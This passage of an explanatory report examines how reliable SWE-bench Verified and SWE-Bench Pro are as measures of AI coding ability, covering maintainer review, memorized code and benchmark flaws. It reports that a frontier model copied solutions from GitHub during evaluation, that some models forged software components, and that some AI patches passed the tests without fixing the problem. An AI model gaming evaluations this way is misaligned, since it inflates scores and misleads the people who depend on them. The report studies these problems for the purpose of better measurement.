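Only the first two are failures that tests are supposed to catch. The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. The 24-point gap is therefore not the share of wrong fixes that pass. Wang and colleagues' estimate of about 6 points is a closer measure of that share, although it comes from different systems and projects.

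METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study published in August 2025, found a similar pattern outside the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects, and its patches passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 patches, of which four had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. One of the four did not fully implement its task, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, a requirement that the later study dropped. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so even an unmergeable patch might save considerable work.

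METR's 2026 result should be read cautiously. The models had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise. METR says it is not claiming a basic limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The maintainers who reviewed the patches lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognized some of the gold patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models that now pass the tests on more than 90% of the tasks.

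METR also compared how fast the two measures were rising. Adjusted acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. If the difference is real, the benchmark exaggerates progress as well as ability, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance. When METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. Five models and three projects are too few to show whether the gap is growing.

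## Memorized code and what rising scores say about progress

Brand and Denain inferred the risk of contamination from the code's age and openness. This evidence can't show how much of the code a model remembers or how much remembering it raises the model's score. Several teams have since tried to measure both.

A model might have memorized the fix for a particular task during training, such as the two lines that resolved Augustin's Django issue. That is no use outside the benchmark. Or it might have learned about the project more generally, and go straight to Django's authentication files when an issue mentions logging in. This helps anyone who works on Django, but it does little for a bank that wants help with its private code.

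### What models can recall

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam published *The SWE-Bench Illusion* in June 2025, the same month as Epoch's report. They gave models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. The projects have about 760 Python files on average, yet models such as OpenAI's o3 got up to 76% right.

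On 245 similar tasks from seven other projects, including pandas, NumPy and PyTorch, the best result was 53%. Those three are also old, public and widely used, so models have presumably seen their code too. That makes the gap with SWE-bench Verified suspicious, although it may partly reflect that some projects have more predictable file names than others.

Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of five-token sequences matched the real code. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and at most 18% on other benchmarks. Both tests show that models know these projects unusually well, but not that they remember the fixes, since a model that knows where Django keeps its login code can name the right file without having seen the patch.

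OpenAI tested recall more directly for its February 2026 post. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the ID, description, gold patch and tests, then allowed it 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply added, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact issue details for some tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many.

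Its published examples differ in how strongly they suggest memorization. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID django-11099, which contains only the project's name and a number. It described the issue, about usernames that end in a line break, and wrote a patch whose changed lines match the gold patch exactly. This is hard to explain without memorization.

GPT-5.2 got the ID of Augustin's issue and most of its title. It named the right file and function and wrote the two-line check. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check above the step that fills in a missing username, the mistake that locks out users who log in by email. The issue itself suggests the check, so GPT-5.2 may have remembered the issue rather than the patch.

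Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The gold patch deletes those lines, so any model attempting the task can access them. The example is better evidence that the model has memorized Astropy code than that it has memorized the fix.

GPT-5.2 probably solved one task, django-14725, because of something it had memorized. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which it apparently knew from a later version's release notes. A model working on a company's unreleased software would have no such release notes to remember.

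Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to count such cases. Human experts showed each model a task's ID and a small part of the issue, revealed more each round, and checked the replies for details not yet revealed. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes replies that only named the right file or function, which a model could do from general knowledge of the project. Models produced details of the patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks. The 18% figure is a better estimate of how often models have memorized a fix, though a model can sometimes guess a short fix from the issue.

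### Disguising the code

A model that can recite a fix might also be able to work it out, so recall doesn't translate directly into extra points. Chen and colleagues therefore changed how the code looks while keeping what it does, and measured how far scores fell. They did this in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the issue in different words. A second model checks that nothing important has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
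2. Software renames the project's own files, classes and functions. It swaps the words inside names consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` elsewhere too. A translator between the model and the code turns the model's commands back into the real names.
3. Software shuffles the order of functions and classes in the files that the gold patch touches, except where one has to come before another.
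4. A model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, bug included.

In the last two steps, the team ran the tests to confirm that the working parts still worked and the bug was still there. After the model finishes, the software converts its changes back and grades them with the usual hidden tests.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop (points) | Drop from renaming alone |
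| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | not tested |

Gemini's drop is not comparable with the others because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming caused most of the drop. Rewriting the issue did not change the scores of the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so the models don't seem to rely much on recognizing an issue's wording.

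The disguise also made the models take more actions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 11 actions per task to 20, and over 80% of the extra actions went to navigating the code. In one Django task, a model took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

One objection is that the disguise might just make code harder to read. Django's `QuerySet` represents a set of results from a database query, and nobody would guess that from the disguised name, `LedgerSuite`. It would probably slow down an engineer who had never seen Django, too.

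Chen and colleagues answered this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring, but the test is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which random variation between runs could plausibly hide. The control also covers only one model.

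The effort figures from the same control are more convincing. On the newer tasks, the disguise raised the number of actions by only 8%, from 16 to 17, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If unhelpful names were the main obstacle, they should have slowed the model down in both places. (The newer tasks are also much harder, though, and a model that is going to fail may give up at about the same point either way.)

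So familiarity, which seems to be mostly with the projects, probably adds several points to the scores of models like these. This supports Brand and Denain's warning that scores may not carry over to private code. The loss is modest, however. DeepSeek's model still solved two-thirds of the disguised tasks, though it took twice as many actions. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and those might lose less.

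### From 74.9% to 97%

In the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, the best result rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, and concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. According to an online digest of the card, the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Failed tasks fell from 96 to about 30.

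Anthropic checked whether memorization could explain the jump. A Claude model read each patch and estimated the probability that the solver had memorized it. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks, using stricter and looser cutoffs. *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the digest, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cutoff on three versions of SWE-bench.

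This is decent evidence that the lead did not come from reciting long fixes. The evidence is weaker for short fixes, because a four-line patch often looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out, and half of the gold patches are about four lines or less. The check also can't detect the kind of familiarity that Chen and colleagues measured, because a model that is familiar with Django's code need not copy anything.

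Results on other benchmarks suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than it looks. *How good is Mythos?* compares the model with publicly released ones and finds it a month or two ahead of the trend on many benchmarks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had been rising about a point a month, and at that pace a 13-point gain would have taken more than a year. Points near the top of this benchmark's scale are evidently a poor measure of progress.

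In *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's post, a creator of SWE-bench said the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, but that developers who had not reached that score still had room to improve. By September, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, leaving 15 tasks unsolved.

### Scores above the ceiling

If the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit faulted were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. Epoch's lower estimate of invalid tasks implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%. In February 2026, the leading score was less than 3 points below 83.6%, so it was reasonable to suspect that the benchmark had little left to measure.

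The later scores exceeded it. To reach 93.9%, a model has to solve about 52 of the 82 faulty tasks even if it solves every sound one. To reach 97.0%, it has to solve at least 67 of them, and that score is also above the higher end of Epoch's range.

One explanation is that many of these tasks were never impossible. OpenAI chose them because o3 did not solve them consistently, so o3 may have solved some occasionally. OpenAI described the faulty ones as "extremely difficult or impossible", which could include tasks that were very hard but solvable.

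Models may also have remembered what the tests require, as with `edit_only`, or looked up the fix during the evaluation. All of these probably contribute, and the score alone can't separate them. Somebody would have to read what the model did on the faulty tasks and check, for example, whether it had any clue to a function name that the tests require.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of longer tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, made the same switch for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that models were approaching the limit of the older benchmark.

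OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the best score on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After an audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of this benchmark too. The best score was again well above the maximum possible if no model could solve a broken task, which here was about 70%. OpenAI did find less memorization than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

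Scale AI released a repaired version in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 391 tasks were repaired and 89 discarded, which left 642. Many of the repairs only changed the grading setup. When engineers rewrote an unclear description, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution tried to solve the new version from the text alone. The team kept the rewrite only if the colleague's solution passed the hidden tests.

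While preparing the new version, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The new version cuts off internet access while the model works. It also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, because some models had forged software components that they could not download.

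Despite these restrictions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, all but four. The weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Some of the earlier failures clearly came from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the tests required a program to drop the ending ".app" from a name, a requirement missing from the task description. No system solved that task before the repair, and all five that attempted it afterwards did.

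Memorization could still account for some of the score, because the fixes were public before the developers trained these models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet does not prevent models from reproducing memorized fixes.

Epoch AI continued to publish SWE-bench Verified scores, but by November 2026 it had labeled the benchmark "Flawed". Its *SWE-bench Verified* page gives no date or reason for the label, and the label doesn't appear in the change log. OpenAI's findings are a likely reason, since Epoch has not raised its own estimate of the error rate.

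### Predicting from the scores

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues on Epoch AI's podcast that a saturated benchmark is still informative. Unless a model cheated, solving nearly all the tasks means it can probably handle similar ones, though it is hard to decide what counts as similar. His colleague Tom Adamczewski says on the same podcast that he has repeatedly expected high scores to affect the economy more than they did.

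Burnham also cites Brand, who co-wrote the 2025 report, as saying that models good at self-contained fixes have changed how programmers work but have not automated the profession. Programmers now spend much more of their time delegating and managing than writing code. Kevin Weil's prediction that AI would largely automate coding by the end of 2025 therefore looks more accurate for writing code than for the rest of the job.

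A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* used SWE-bench Verified scores to estimate METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a human needs. The commenter assumed that the probability of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and calculated where the curve had to lie to produce each score.

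Another commenter objected that the resulting 50% horizon was only about three times the 80% horizon, when the usual ratio is five or six. A ratio of about three would follow if a task were a chain of steps that each had the same independent chance of failure, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1. The commenter preferred to extrapolate from SWE-Bench Pro, which gave Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 2.5 to 4 hours, though this estimate came with many caveats about memorization.

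Any such conversion is unreliable because the benchmark has so few long tasks. OpenAI's reviewers expected only three of the 500 tasks to take more than four hours, so a model that failed all three would lose 0.6 percentage points. Any estimate of how a model that scores 94% would do on longer work therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.
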